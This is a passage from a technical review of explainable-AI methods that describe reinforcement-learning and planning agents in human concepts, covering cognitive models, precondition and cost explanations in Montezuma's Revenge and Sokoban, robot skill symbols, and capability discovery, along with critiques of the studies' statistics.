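The expert's vocabulary has four situations and three actions, which makes 12 possible pairings. The expert wrote four of them, and the model produced the other eight over the 100 runs. It produced "way clear, go around" an average of 10.00 times per run, "blocked, select orange" 9.98 times, "orange only, go around" 5.48 times and "orange only, select green" 3.03 times. Each of the remaining four appeared, on average, less than once every two runs.

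The model produced "blocked, select orange", which is true of the agent, about as often as "way clear, go around", which is false. It copies the action from the retrieved record without checking what the agent actually did. Somers and colleagues could tell which pairing was true because they had already evaluated the agent. They reasonably treat the two together as a sign that the agent confuses the situations, but they did not learn from the model alone how the agent behaves when the way is blocked.

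None of the eight pairings contains a new word. The third group in the t-SNE picture was easy to name because the expert had already supplied "green" and "orange". If the network had grouped situations by the distance between the beacons, the records would have had no entry for that distance. The model's predictions might have been poor, but they would not have shown that a word was missing or which one it was. Sreedharan and colleagues developed a different test to detect missing words, for concepts supplied by users.

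### Later work

The group's later papers extended the cognitive model to other tasks but did not repeat this test on a larger agent. *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2019) returned to the beacon game with 20 records, this time storing the agent's own actions. It says the 2018 study compared activations by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers, but the 2018 paper says Euclidean distance. It is therefore unclear which measure produced the published rates.

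The 2019 model averages the actions in all its records as Σ Pᵢvᵢ. Here vᵢ is 1 if record i contains the action being predicted and 0 if not, and the weight Pᵢ grows with the record's similarity to the current situation. The derivative of this average with respect to an entry such as "blocking" measures how strongly that entry influences the prediction, which the paper calls *salience*.

In a blocked situation, the model correctly predicted that the agent would click orange. The orange beacon had the largest salience, while "blocking" had a negative salience of greater magnitude than the green beacon's. The paper again concludes that the agent has not formed the concept. But if the agent ignores blocking, the salience of "blocking" should be close to zero. The paper interprets zero salience this way in another example, where a faulty program never loads water onto a drone. The non-zero value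 for "blocking" may come from the 20 records rather than from the agent's network.

The 2019 paper also tried salience on an agent that flies a simulated drone over a grid to a lost hiker, but only as a prototype. In *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues modelled an agent that has to get past a predator on a 10-by-10 grid. Their records contained eight hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the predator and the angle to the goal, and no activations. The model predicted about 85 per cent of the agent's moves. When it played by itself, it reached the goal in 94 per cent of games, compared with 100 per cent for the agent.

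Using a second model built from a human expert's games, the group found that both players lured the predator away by standing still, but the human tended to approach it head-on and the agent diagonally. This comparison is useful and in familiar terms, but without the activations, the model can no longer be used to test whether the agent's network has a counterpart for an expert's term.

XAITK's toolkit page for the method, *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling*, likewise mentions only a gridworld and leaves more complex environments to future models. In *Cognitive Saliency of Features in Cyber-attacker Decision Making*, Cranford, Somers and colleagues applied salience to a model of human decisions in a cyber security game rather than to a larger trained agent.

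The beacon and grid papers did not test whether the explanations help people. The group also took part in COGLE, a project on explaining the decisions of delivery drones, which included a user study. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021) reports that explanations given after each decision had only a small effect on how well users learned to judge which of two drones was better for a mission. COGLE's explanations included written comparisons and maps of risks, so this is only indirect evidence about the cognitive model.

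## User-supplied concepts in Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban

Sreedharan and colleagues developed a system that can sometimes reveal that a vocabulary lacks a word, which the cognitive model in the beacon study could not do for the expert's list. The person who wants the explanation supplies the concepts, and the system explains only why the agent followed its plan instead of the one that person had in mind.

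The system needs a model of the task that it can run. Given a state and an action, the model must return the next state and the cost of the action, or report that the action failed. It can be a game simulator, a table or a neural network, because the system doesn't need to inspect how the model works.

The person's alternative plan is called the *foil*. The system runs it in the model to see whether it fails, or succeeds but has a higher cost than the agent's plan. If the foil is just as good, the agent can switch to it. The system adds a final action that works only in goal states, so that a plan that stops short of the goal counts as a failure.

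In the skull example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent climbs down to the lowest level before it jumps over the skull, and its plan has a total cost of 20. The user's foil is to walk left through the skull instead. According to the model, "move left" fails there, so the system looks for a *precondition*, a condition that must hold for an action to work. It explains that "move left" failed because the precondition "no skull on the left" was false.

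### Striking out concepts

Each concept on the user's list has a classifier, a program trained on examples to decide whether the concept is true in a given state. The system also adds the negation of every concept, then searches for an action's preconditions by elimination. A precondition must be true in every state where the action works, so the system rules out any concept that is false in even one of those states.

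Suppose five concepts are false in the state where "move left" failed. The table shows what happens to them as the system samples three states where "move left" works. A dash means an earlier sample already ruled out the concept.

| Concept | Agent on top platform | Agent on middle platform | Agent on lowest level, skull to its right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skull on the left | true | true | true |
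| On a ladder | false | – | – |
| Holding the key | false | – | – |
| On the top platform | true | false | – |
| Above the lowest level | true | true | false |

Only "no skull on the left" remains. To find such states, the system takes short random walks from states on the plan or the foil, up to a fixed number of samples.

The walks stay close to the two plans, so the answer may hold only in that part of the game. Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out that the full precondition is "not next to skull or has sword". The player cannot get a sword on the first screen, so a search confined to that screen finds only "not next to skull". This shorter answer is easier to understand, but it will mislead a player who later finds a sword.

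### An empty list

If the user had not thought of "no skull on the left", the third sample would have eliminated the last candidate. Something in the state must have made the action fail, so having no candidates left means that no single concept in the user's vocabulary describes the cause. The system then reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. Hayes and Shah's system does not report this when its answers grow too long.

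The list can also become empty even when the user has supplied every concept needed. An agent carrying the sword can move left when the skull is on its left, which removes "no skull on the left" from the list. An agent without the sword can move left when no skull is there, which removes "has a sword". Neither concept is a precondition by itself, but "no skull on the left or has a sword" is.

Sreedharan and colleagues handle such cases by treating combinations of concepts as concepts themselves. Any logical condition can be rewritten as clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins concepts or their negations by "or". Each clause can count as one concept. This adds no work for the user, but it gives the system more candidates to test. With ten concepts and their negations, there are 1,023 candidates, because that many different clauses are false in the failing state.

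Adding all the clauses would make an empty list proof that the vocabulary is too coarse, as it was for the maze agent that turned left and right in identically described states. The longest candidate joins with "or" everything that was false in the failing state, so it is false only in states with exactly the same description. It is ruled out only if the action works in one of those states. But a list that is not empty would be less reassuring, because the longest clause means only that the action might work if something were different.

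Classifier errors can also empty the list, as happened in early runs on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The classifiers were right 99.72 per cent of the time on average, but if a classifier misses a true concept in 0.28 per cent of states, the real precondition has only about a one in four chance of surviving 500 working states under strict elimination. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore changed the search so that a contrary sample lowers a concept's probability, and the search drops the concept only when that probability falls below 0.01. The revised search found the expected precondition for all four foils they tried in the game.

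The list included the right concept in each of these tests. The tests show that the system can identify a precondition when the list has a concept for it, but not how reliably it detects that a concept is missing.

### Correlates and confidence

A missing word can also go unnoticed. Suppose that "no skull on the left" is not on the list and the random walks reach the lowest level only beside the skull. The samples then don't rule out "above the lowest level", so the system explains that the agent can move left only above the lowest level. This explanation is false, but it fits every state the system has sampled.

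More samples would expose this mistake, but they would not help if the game always drew a torch next to the skull, because "no torch on the left" would then be true in exactly the same states as the real precondition. To separate the two, someone would have to create a state that the game never produces.

The system attaches a probability to each surviving concept. Let q be the probability that the concept is a precondition before a new sample, and p the share of all states in which the concept is true. If the concept is a precondition, it must be true in any state where the action works. If it is not, the system assumes that it is true there with its usual frequency, p. When the concept turns out to be true in a working state, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

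q / (q + p(1 − q)).

Suppose the probability q starts at 0.5. For a concept that is true in a fifth of all states, it rises to 0.83 after one sample and 0.99 after three. It rises very little for a concept that is true in almost every state, because that concept would probably be true in the sampled states anyway. The rarest concept in the *Montezuma's Revenge* tests was true in 0.05 per cent of states, so its negation was true in 99.95 per cent. For that negation, 100 samples raise the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.51.

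This explains the lowest confidence Sreedharan and colleagues report, 0.511 for a first-screen foil whose missing precondition was a very common concept. Confidence for the foil on the fourth screen reached 0.86. Their appendix gives a mean of 0.5044 for the three first-screen foils, which cannot be right if 0.511 was the lowest.

The system still picked the right concept in the 0.511 case, because about 100 samples had eliminated all the others. Elimination is a good reason to trust the choice only if the true precondition was on the list. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* says that the last remaining concept must be the answer when the list is guaranteed to be exhaustive. Nobody can guarantee that for a list a user has just made up, so 0.511 is a fair summary of what the samples alone had established. But someone has to set the minimum confidence at which the system may give an explanation,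 and any minimum above 0.511 would have suppressed a correct one.

The formula overrates concepts that merely correlate with working states, because it is based on the assumption that a concept which is not a precondition is no more common in those states than elsewhere. Sreedharan and colleagues checked this assumption in Sokoban with a switch, where the largest difference in frequency was 0.018, so it did little harm in that game. They also treated the concepts as independent, although many of those that users supplied described similar things or even the same thing. Duplicates that always mean the same thing are harmless, since either word makes a good explanation, but words that coincide only in the states the system visited are a problem.

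### Rules about cost

A foil may work but have a higher cost than the agent's plan. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers added a high-cost "attack" action that gets the agent past the skull. The system's explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's entire plan costs 20.

In general, the system chooses for each action aᵢ in the foil a set of concepts Cᵢ that are true when the agent takes it. It then estimates c(Cᵢ, aᵢ), the lowest cost of that action in any state where those concepts are true. The explanation succeeds if

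Σᵢ c(Cᵢ, aᵢ) > cost of the agent's plan.

One of the Sokoban games has a switch, and pushing a box costs 10 while the switch is off. All other actions cost 1. Suppose the agent makes a detour to turn on the switch and finishes in 14 steps, at a cost of 14. A user proposes an alternative plan, called the foil, that skips the switch and takes six moves and two pushes. The rule "a push costs at least 10 when the switch is off" means the foil costs at least 6 + 2 × 10 = 26, so one concept is enough to show that the agent's plan costs less. The search tries one concept per step, then two, and so on, and stops as soon as the foil's total exceeds the cost of the agent's plan. If the full vocabulary is not enough, the search reports that a concept is missing.

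The lowest cost in a sample can be higher than the true minimum but never lower. A rule such as "at least 500" may therefore overstate the minimum cost if the system has not sampled the lowest-cost case.

Preconditions and costs also cover only part of what an explanation can contain. "This move controls the centre" may explain a chess move, but it is neither a precondition nor a cost. *State2Explanation* (2023) proposes a wider definition, in which concepts come from human knowledge of the task and describe an action in the context of the goal. The definition leaves room for some actions to have no such explanation.

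### Where the words and plans came from

For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers wrote the concepts themselves, ten for each screen. For Sokoban, they asked graduate students who did not know the research. The students played the game on a web page, saw three example concepts from Pac-Man, and then described facts about the game that they thought mattered for particular actions. Six students produced 25 different concepts for the version with the switch. Seven produced 38 for another version, in which pushing a box from certain pink squares carries a larger penalty. The researchers kept the concepts that appeared often enough in the game, which left 18 for the first version and 32 for the second.

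These lists contained the concepts the explanations needed, which is encouraging given how small the groups were. But the switch and the pink squares were brightly coloured features of simple games, and the students knew they were looking for facts relevant to an action.

The researchers wrote a script for each of the students' descriptions to find states in which it was true or false, and trained neural networks on the results. The networks agreed with the scripts 99.46 per cent of the time in the switch game and 99.34 per cent in the other. If a researcher had misunderstood a description, the network would have learned the wrong concept and scored just as well. Misunderstanding was a real possibility, since the researchers had dropped a few descriptions that they could not make sense of.

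The researchers also created the foils by playing the games themselves, and did the same for the agent's plans in Sokoban. The explanations they tested therefore covered why a game penalises certain plans, not the decisions of a trained agent. This limit makes no difference to a person comparing two plans, but Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations describe the agent's behaviour only to the extent that it reasons correctly with its own model, and that otherwise people may trust the agent more than it deserves.

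The method could come closer to the distinctions an agent itself makes if its classifiers took a network's activations as input, which is possible in principle. In these tests, their inputs were the game's memory or pictures of the board.

### Do the explanations help?

In the first user study, students saw two explanations of why a foil was worse and chose the more useful one. For foils that failed, one explanation named the missing precondition and the other only identified the action and the state in which it failed. Nineteen of 20 students chose the precondition. For foils that cost too much, students chose between a cost rule and a list of each step's cost. In the main results, 16 of 20 chose the cost rule, but the appendix gives the number as 14.

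This discrepancy matters because, if the students had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11.5 per cent for 14 to 6. The published p-value of 0.03 matches neither. The students clearly preferred the precondition explanations, but may not have had a clear preference for cost rules. They rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for cost rules. The few who said what else they wanted generally asked for more about how the game worked, such as which actions would have been possible in the failed state.

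The second study measured whether explanations helped people play. Sixty students played a version of Sokoban in which pushing the box with the switch off ended the game. The researchers asked them to finish within three minutes and offered bonuses to the fastest. After a failed action, one group read which precondition was missing. The other saw a saliency map of what a trained agent would focus on, and the highlighted area always included the switch. Both groups then started again.

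The researchers discarded 12 responses because the students had not confirmed that they looked at the explanation. Of the remaining students, the 23 with concept explanations took an average of 43.78 seconds and 35.87 steps, while the 25 with saliency maps took 134.24 seconds and 52.64 steps. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and p = 0.038 for steps).

The difference in time probably comes largely from a few very slow players. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the saliency group is plus or minus 61.72 seconds, which for 25 people implies a standard deviation of about 150 seconds. Times between zero and three minutes could not vary that much, so some people must have gone well over the limit. The step counts, which differ by a factor of roughly one and a half, may better reflect the typical player. Discarding people based on whether they had looked at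 the explanation could also have biased the comparison if one kind of explanation was easier to ignore.

Even so, the result fits the argument that highlighting an object cannot state a rule about it. The concept group read the rule they needed, while the saliency group had to work it out from a picture. The study did not compare users' words with a researcher's or a machine's, so it gives no evidence about which are better. The players were not the students who had supplied the concepts, and both groups studied five concepts and took a quiz on them before playing. After this brief lesson, the players could use words that other people had chosen, which is mildly encouraging for teaching people unfamiliar terms.

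### Why take the words from people?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue for this approach. They take no side on whether an AI system needs symbols for its own reasoning, but ask whether it needs them to communicate with people. They consider three ways of communicating. People could learn the system's internal representations, which they call a poor way for people to design their own future. Both sides could exchange only images and recorded movements, which they reject as too laborious. Or the system could maintain an extra layer of symbols that people already understand, and translate its explanations into them.

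They choose the third because they think communication between people and machines should benefit people. This is also why they doubt the value of symbols that a machine invents for its own efficiency, including those that robots learn from their own skills. The same layer would also let people give advice in their own terms, for example by telling the agent which states to avoid.

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that, for any finite task, a vocabulary with one concept per state is enough to reproduce the effects and cost of every action, but such a vocabulary would be useless to a listener.

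One could instead force the agent to make its decisions in human terms, which would guarantee that it uses the concepts in the explanation. Sreedharan and Kambhampati object that the vocabulary would then limit how well the agent can perform. If the vocabulary serves only for explanation, the agent can use whatever representation works best and the user's list of concepts can be incomplete, but there is no guarantee that the agent uses those concepts.

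The argument is strongest where people already have good words for the task, as they do for skulls, keys and switches, and weaker as a prediction about machines. Researchers can measure whether a network's distinctions match human ones, and the maze agent's cheese-tracking grids show that they sometimes do, at least roughly.

### Collecting, grounding and expanding a vocabulary

Kambhampati and colleagues describe three problems that a system that uses human symbols must solve. The first is collecting the words. Asking each user for a full list would be tiring, so they suggest shared databases for particular fields, lists taken from documents, and existing software that recognises everyday objects and the relations between them. Many systems and users could then share the work of collecting the words.

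The words must then be grounded in a way that matches how the person hearing the explanation understands them. For everyday words, large sets of labelled examples from the public are usually good enough, since people mostly agree on what counts as a door. A specialist may use a term differently, and the system may then need examples from that person. Kambhampati and colleagues expect every grounding to contain errors, so the system must either allow for those errors or go back to the user.

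The third problem is expanding the vocabulary when it is too small. The system has to detect that a concept is missing and then get it from someone. If it simply asks for more concepts, people may offer many irrelevant ones. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests showing the user the state where the action failed next to one where it worked, and asking for a concept that is absent from the first and present in the second. The system then shows more states where the action worked. If the user finds one that lacks the proposed concept, they have to think of a different concept. Choosing working states that closely resemble the failed one leaves fewer differences to consider, and a saliency map can highlight the relevant part of the image.

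This is the same elimination search, except that a person proposes the candidates. It may produce a correlate for the same reasons. In 2021, Sreedharan and Kambhampati still described the directed search for missing concepts as an open problem.

The group later studied the easier case in which the user already knows the missing word. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that learns new concepts so that users can tell an agent what to avoid. In a simplified version of Minecraft, the agent has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area, but the user wants it to stay out of the storage area. PRESCA has no classifier for "in the storage area".

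PRESCA could show the user random states and ask whether the agent is in the storage area, but this is slow when the concept is rarely true. If the agent were there in one state in 100, finding 100 positive examples would take about 10,000 questions. PRESCA therefore asks the user how the new concept relates to one it already knows. In this case, the agent has to be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder. PRESCA explores at random until "has the broken ladder" changes from false to true, and the state just before the change must be a positive example. States a few steps away are probably positive too, and states chosen at random are probably negative. The user confirms or corrects these guesses.

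With this help, PRESCA needed 303 answers to collect 100 positive and 200 negative examples. When the nearest known concept was two or three links away, it needed 381 or 382 answers, and the user also had to outline the relevant part of 15 or 30 pictures. Without those outlines, it needed 527 or 689 answers. The retrained agent delivered the ladder and avoided the storage area on all ten maps, while an agent trained without the preference always entered it.

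The user in these tests was a program that always answered correctly. Real people make mistakes and get bored, and at five seconds per answer, 303 answers take about 25 minutes. Soni and colleagues point out that the system keeps each new concept for later users, which spreads the effort of answering over more people if those users understand the word in the same way.

PRESCA would be harder to use for explanations. A person stating a preference knows which concept is missing and can often say how it relates to others. Someone who asks why the agent did not walk through the skull may not know that the skull matters, and asking them how it relates to other concepts would be asking them for the explanation they want.

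The hardest case is a user who has no word for the missing concept because they have never drawn the distinction. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* says its authors know of no sufficiently general method for teaching users new concepts and finding intuitive labels for them. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that explanations of superhuman systems may require teaching such concepts. This weakens the rule that shared symbols should come from people. If a system may teach a new term when no human word will do, the choice between human and machine words depends on how well each explains the decision and how much effort it takes to learn. Other researchers have argued for deliberately training new words into language models.

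## Symbols that robots learn for planning

A robot can derive a vocabulary from its own skills, although Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that such symbols would mean much to people. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) worked out which distinctions a robot needs to plan sequences of skills. A *skill* is a control program, such as one for opening a cupboard, plus the states in which it can start and a rule for when it stops.

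The first example is a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. The robot may be on a small grid, on a large grid or in a real room, where it has cameras and motors. Once it has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, it needs only four yes-or-no facts to plan in all three cases: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open. Nobody has to list these facts in advance, because they follow from what the skills require and change.

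### A plan with two skills

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, and its state is its distance in metres from one end. Its "go to the door" skill can start anywhere between 0 and 7 and always stops somewhere between 7.6 and 7.9. Its "push the door" skill can start anywhere between 7.5 and 8. The robot is now somewhere between 2 and 3. The plan "go to the door, then push it" is certain to work, wherever in these ranges the robot starts and stops, because 2 to 3 lies inside 0 to 7, and 7.6 to 7.9 lies inside 7.5 to 8.

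In general, let Z be the set of states the robot may be in at the beginning, I₁ and I₂ the sets in which the two skills can start, and Z₁ the set of states the robot may be in after the first skill. The plan is certain to work if and only if

Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂,

where ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". A longer plan adds one such condition per skill. Konidaris and colleagues define a *symbol* as a name for a set of states, along with a test that the robot can run to find out whether its current state belongs to the set. They prove that a robot can judge every possible plan if it has a symbol for each skill's start set and a way to compute the set of states in which each skill leaves it. Any other correct method has to express the same conditions.

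The skills therefore determine the vocabulary. Even if the robot can see the door's colour, colour gets no symbol, because neither skill depends on it. If somebody adds an "unlock the door" skill that can start only between 7.7 and 7.8, the robot needs a distinction it could ignore before. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, states the general rule that adding high-level skills must result in a new representation. A co-worker who had learned the robot's old words might then have to learn new ones.

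If the robot explained a skill using a symbol for that skill's own start set, the explanation would be as circular as one that used "leftish". A listener learns nothing from "It pushed the door because it was in a state from which it can push the door." The program that Konidaris and colleagues wrote avoids this by building its vocabulary from the sets in which skills end, then combining those symbols to describe when a skill can start. In the corridor, the robot can push the door because it is in a place where "go to the door" ends, and a person can check that without watching the robot push.

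The set of states in which a skill can end may depend on where it began. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to a different room from each door, so Konidaris and colleagues would split it into one skill per door. Most skills also leave part of the state unchanged. For example, opening a cupboard does not move a bottle on the other side of the room. The program therefore sorts the numbers that describe the state into groups that skills always change together, and gives each group its own symbols where possible. Otherwise it would need a separate symbol for every combination of door, bottle and robot position. In the worst case, the description can still be exponentially larger than the number of skills.

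Real skills also fail sometimes. If "go to the door" stopped anywhere between 7.4 and 7.9 with equal probability, the second condition would be false, but the robot could still push the door in 0.4/0.5 = 80 per cent of cases. Konidaris and colleagues therefore replace the end set with a probability distribution over states, and the start set with a classifier that gives the probability that the skill can start. Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives the probability that the robot can carry out the whole plan.

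Learning from experience makes this version necessary even when skills are reliable. In a simulated playroom, a hand has to be within 0.05 units of a button to press it, and the skill that moves the hand to the button stops it within that distance. A classifier trained on 5,000 examples put one of the limits for pressing at about 0.046. A program that used strict sets would then reject the plan of moving the hand to the button and pressing it, although the plan works.

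### A bottle, a cupboard and a cooler

Konidaris and colleagues tried the probabilistic version on Anathema Device, a mobile robot with two arms. Its room contained a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a switch for a lamp inside the cupboard, and its task was to move the bottle from one container to the other. The robot could not open or close a container while holding the bottle. The open cupboard door blocked access to the switch. When the lamp was on, it was too bright for the robot to detect the bottle in the cupboard.

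Nobody wrote these facts down for the robot, but people programmed ten skills and attached printed tags to handles and other objects so that the skills could find them. They also chose which skills the robot would practise, to cover the possibilities evenly. The robot recorded its state before and after each of 167 skill executions. Each state consisted of 30 numbers: three for the robot's position and heading, 12 for the joints of its arms, and 15 that summarised what its depth camera detected in and around the two containers.

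From these records the program produced 12 rules. They contain 12 symbols, with names such as "symbol5". The rule for picking up the bottle from the cupboard has five conditions:

| Symbol | How the researchers interpret it |
|---|---|
| symbol1 | The robot is in front of the cupboard |
| symbol3 | Its arms are in their resting position, so it is not carrying anything |
| symbol5 | The cupboard is open |
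| symbol6 | The switch is up, so the lamp is off |
| symbol11 | There is no object in the cooler |

With these rules, a standard planning program took five milliseconds to plan how to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, and four to plan the reverse. The first task began with both containers closed and the lamp on. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It drove to the cupboard, switched off the lamp, opened the cupboard, drove back for the bottle, put it in the cupboard and closed both containers.

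The rules explain this detour well once someone has replaced the symbols with English. The robot left the bottle in the cooler at first because it can open the cupboard only when carrying nothing. It switched off the lamp before opening the cupboard because it can reach the switch only when the cupboard is closed.

These explanations are also more likely to reflect how the agent made its decision than those of Hayes and Shah or Sreedharan and colleagues, whose formulas and preconditions can be correct without playing any part in that decision. Anathema's planning program chose the actions by applying these rules. However, the explanations only cover the choice of skills. They can explain why the robot opened the cupboard at that moment, but not why its arm took a particular path to the handle.

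The experiment is weaker evidence of how well the method works in general. Konidaris and colleagues describe how the two plans unfolded but give no success rate over repeated trials. They call the demonstration very limited because it involved few skills and a room arranged to keep things simple.

### Sets without names

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez claimed in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, a forerunner of the 2018 paper, that their result "eliminates the symbol design problem". This is largely fair for planning, but the result solves half of the problem for explanation, because the program chose the distinctions and the researchers still had to work out what each one was. To do this, they took 200 samples of each symbol, averaged them into a picture and looked at what it showed.

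Their interpretations are sensible, but some go beyond what the tests measure. The test for symbol3 uses the angles of the arm joints. It coincides with "not carrying anything" because every skill ends with the robot returning its arms to their resting position, unless it is holding an object, which it keeps up high. If someone put a bottle cap into the gripper of a resting arm, symbol3 would still be true even though the robot was carrying something.

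Symbol6 has a different weakness. "The switch is up" fits the pictures, but the switch matters only because it controls the lamp. None of the 30 numbers in the robot's state measures brightness, so the program could not form a symbol for "the lamp is on". As a result, nothing in the rules explains why the switch has to be up. The rule would also be wrong if the bulb burned out, because the robot could then pick up the bottle with the switch down.

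The vocabulary also has no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". Konidaris and colleagues point out that such a symbol would be redundant, since the bottle can only be in the cupboard, in the cooler or in the robot's gripper. To ask the robot to put the bottle in the cupboard, they had to specify that its arms should be at rest and the cooler should be empty. A planning program can use this goal as easily as a direct statement. But "it reached into the cupboard because there was nothing in the cooler" is a strange explanation for anyone who doesn't know that the bottle has only three possible places. The planning program would also still treat the bottle as being in the cupboard if a visitor had taken it home.

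The Treasure Game, a computer game, provides an example of a condition that is good for planning but wrong as an explanation. In the game, an agent uses ladders, jumps and switches to reach a treasure and bring it back. Konidaris and colleagues gave the agent nine skills and let it perform randomly chosen ones 4,000 times. Their program extracted 30 symbols and 345 rules. A planning program then solved the whole game, which takes at least 42 skill executions, in less than a fifth of a second.

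The agent learned a condition for when it can climb down the top ladder. The ladder occupies the only open space at that height, so every example from up there was a success, and the learned condition is, in effect, that the agent is high enough. This does no harm in planning, because the agent can never be at that height and away from the ladder. But the explanation "it could climb down because it was high up" leaves out the ladder, and no number of successful plans in this game would expose the mistake. Explaining that the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* can move left only above the lowest level is the same kind of mistake.

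The symbols can also be finer than a person's words. In the same game, a person would say that the agent is standing on the block in the middle. The program represents this with two symbols, one of nine for the agent's height and one of ten for its horizontal position. Each symbol is easy to identify from a picture, but 19 unnamed positions are a lot for a listener to learn, and whoever writes the explanation has to combine them into "on the block".

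Finally, the rules contain errors. According to one of Anathema's rules, driving to the cupboard has a 4 per cent chance of moving the switch. Konidaris and colleagues traced this to a single recording in which compression of the camera data made the switch appear to have moved. If the robot checked the switch after every drive, the explanation "It checked because driving sometimes moves the switch" would match the robot's rules even though driving does not move the switch.

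### Other divisions of labour

Later researchers changed what people have to provide. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) connects the 2018 procedure to a robot control system that discovers its own goals and learns its own skills, so nobody has to program the skills first. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) derives symbols from raw demonstrations of a task, then uses the symbols to learn skills. Neither method gives its symbols names that people know. According to *Learning Portable Representations*, a major shortcoming of the 2018 method is that it grounds its symbols in the current task. The symbols may therefore differ from one task to the next.

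*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) instead begins with named predicates such as "HandEmpty(robot)" and learns skills that make particular predicates true or false. The names are available from the start, but the robot learns only skills that the given predicates can describe.

### Capabilities in the user's words

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, also start from a person's predicates, but use them to describe an agent that already exists. They distinguish an agent's actions, such as keystrokes, from its *capabilities*, the larger changes it can bring about using its planning method or policy. Two agents with the same keys can have different capabilities if one plans better. The user supplies the words for states, and the system identifies the agent's capabilities. Konidaris and colleagues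 do the reverse, starting from known skills and deriving the state symbols.

The system needs a simulator the agent can act in and, for each predicate, a program that checks whether it is true in a given state. One of the test games resembles *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The vocabulary has seven predicates, including "at", "next to", "alive" and "has key".

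The system gives the agent random tasks and records every state the agent passes through. It translates each state into the user's predicates and deletes repetitions. If Link turns on the spot, for instance, the screen changes but no predicate does, so the turn is dropped from the record. Each remaining change is a candidate capability. When Link defeats Ganon, "alive" becomes false for Ganon and the square Ganon stood on becomes clear. The system then replaces the specific characters and squares with variables, so one description covers a monster anywhere on the board.

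A recording shows what was true before the change, but not which of those facts were necessary. For each predicate, the system considers three possibilities: the capability requires the predicate to be true, requires it to be false, or does not depend on it. It looks for a situation in which two of these lead to different predictions and tests the agent there. To test the predicate "the monster is alive", it can put Link next to a living Ganon and ask the agent to reach the same state without Ganon. The agent succeeds, so the capability does not require Ganon to be dead already. The system translates both states back into the form that the agent uses, so the agent does not need to know the user's words.

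For Ganon, the system produces a capability labelled "c4". It applies when the player and the monster are at different squares, and the monster is alive and next to the player. The player can then act so that the monster is no longer alive or at its square, the square is empty and the player is no longer next to the monster. A person can see that this means "defeat the monster", although the system has no such phrase. Capabilities now need names instead of states, but they are much easier to name because their descriptions use words the user already knows.

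Verma and colleagues prove that the descriptions agree with the recordings and that the agent can do what they describe. They also prove that the system will eventually find every capability the predicates can express, if it keeps receiving varied recordings. The proofs apply to games without chance or hidden information and depend on two further conditions.

The method assumes that the user's predicates are sufficient to describe what the agent can do, and that the agent can move between any two states that have the same description. The predicates in the Zelda game don't include which way Link is facing, although he can attack only a monster in front of him. This omission is harmless because Link can turn around.

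The guarantee would not apply in a game where Link needs an arrow to defeat Ganon and cannot get more, if the user has no predicate for arrows. States with and without arrows would have the same description, but Link could defeat Ganon in only some of them. The description of "defeat the monster" could then imply that Link can defeat Ganon when he has no arrows. Sreedharan and colleagues' system can at least report that a concept is missing when it has no candidates left, while the proofs here assume that no concept is missing.

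Even the harmless omission limits what the system can explain. If an observer asks why Link turned left before attacking, the vocabulary cannot express the answer. This limit is acceptable in a summary of what an agent can do, and Verma and colleagues say that they want to help people understand what types of problem an agent could solve, rather than how it solves them. But a list of capabilities answers few questions about why an agent did one thing when it could have done another.

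### Tests on games and people

Verma and colleagues tested the system on four games of this kind, with boards of different sizes. In the other three, the player cooks pasta, pushes blocks into holes to reach some cheese, and builds a snowman. Some agents searched for a solution to each task, while others followed a fixed policy. The system needed more tests on larger boards. It also almost always needed more tests for the agents with a fixed policy, because they often could not pass through the states that the system had chosen. Each test took these agents less time because they did not have to search.

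The method assumes nothing about the agent's internals, so it should also apply to a neural network. But the researchers wrote the policies of the agents they tested by hand. The tests therefore do not show what happens when an agent has learned distinctions that the user's predicates leave out, which is where a vocabulary mismatch would be most likely.

In a user study, 108 people recruited online read the rules of the Zelda game. Half then read descriptions of the keystrokes and half read descriptions of six capabilities. To help the second group understand the capabilities, the researchers asked them to choose a short summary of each one from a list of eight. The keystroke group did the same with a list of five. Everyone then answered five questions. For each, they saw pictures of the game at the start and at the end, and said which sequence of keystrokes or capabilities would lead from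 one to the other.

The researchers discarded 23 responses and analysed 41 from the keystroke group and 43 from the capability group, which leaves one person unaccounted for. The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster and got more answers right.

This shows that people find it easier to reason about an agent in large steps than in keystrokes. It is less clear how much the vocabulary contributed. A sequence such as "defeat the monster, take the key, open the door" is much shorter than the keystrokes that carry it out, so the capability group had less to keep track of. The two groups were also offered different answers, and the lists of summaries gave people capability names written by a researcher. A better test of the vocabulary would give one group the same capabilities with unfamiliar labels for the states, such as those that Anathema's program produced.

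### Can a model supply the names?

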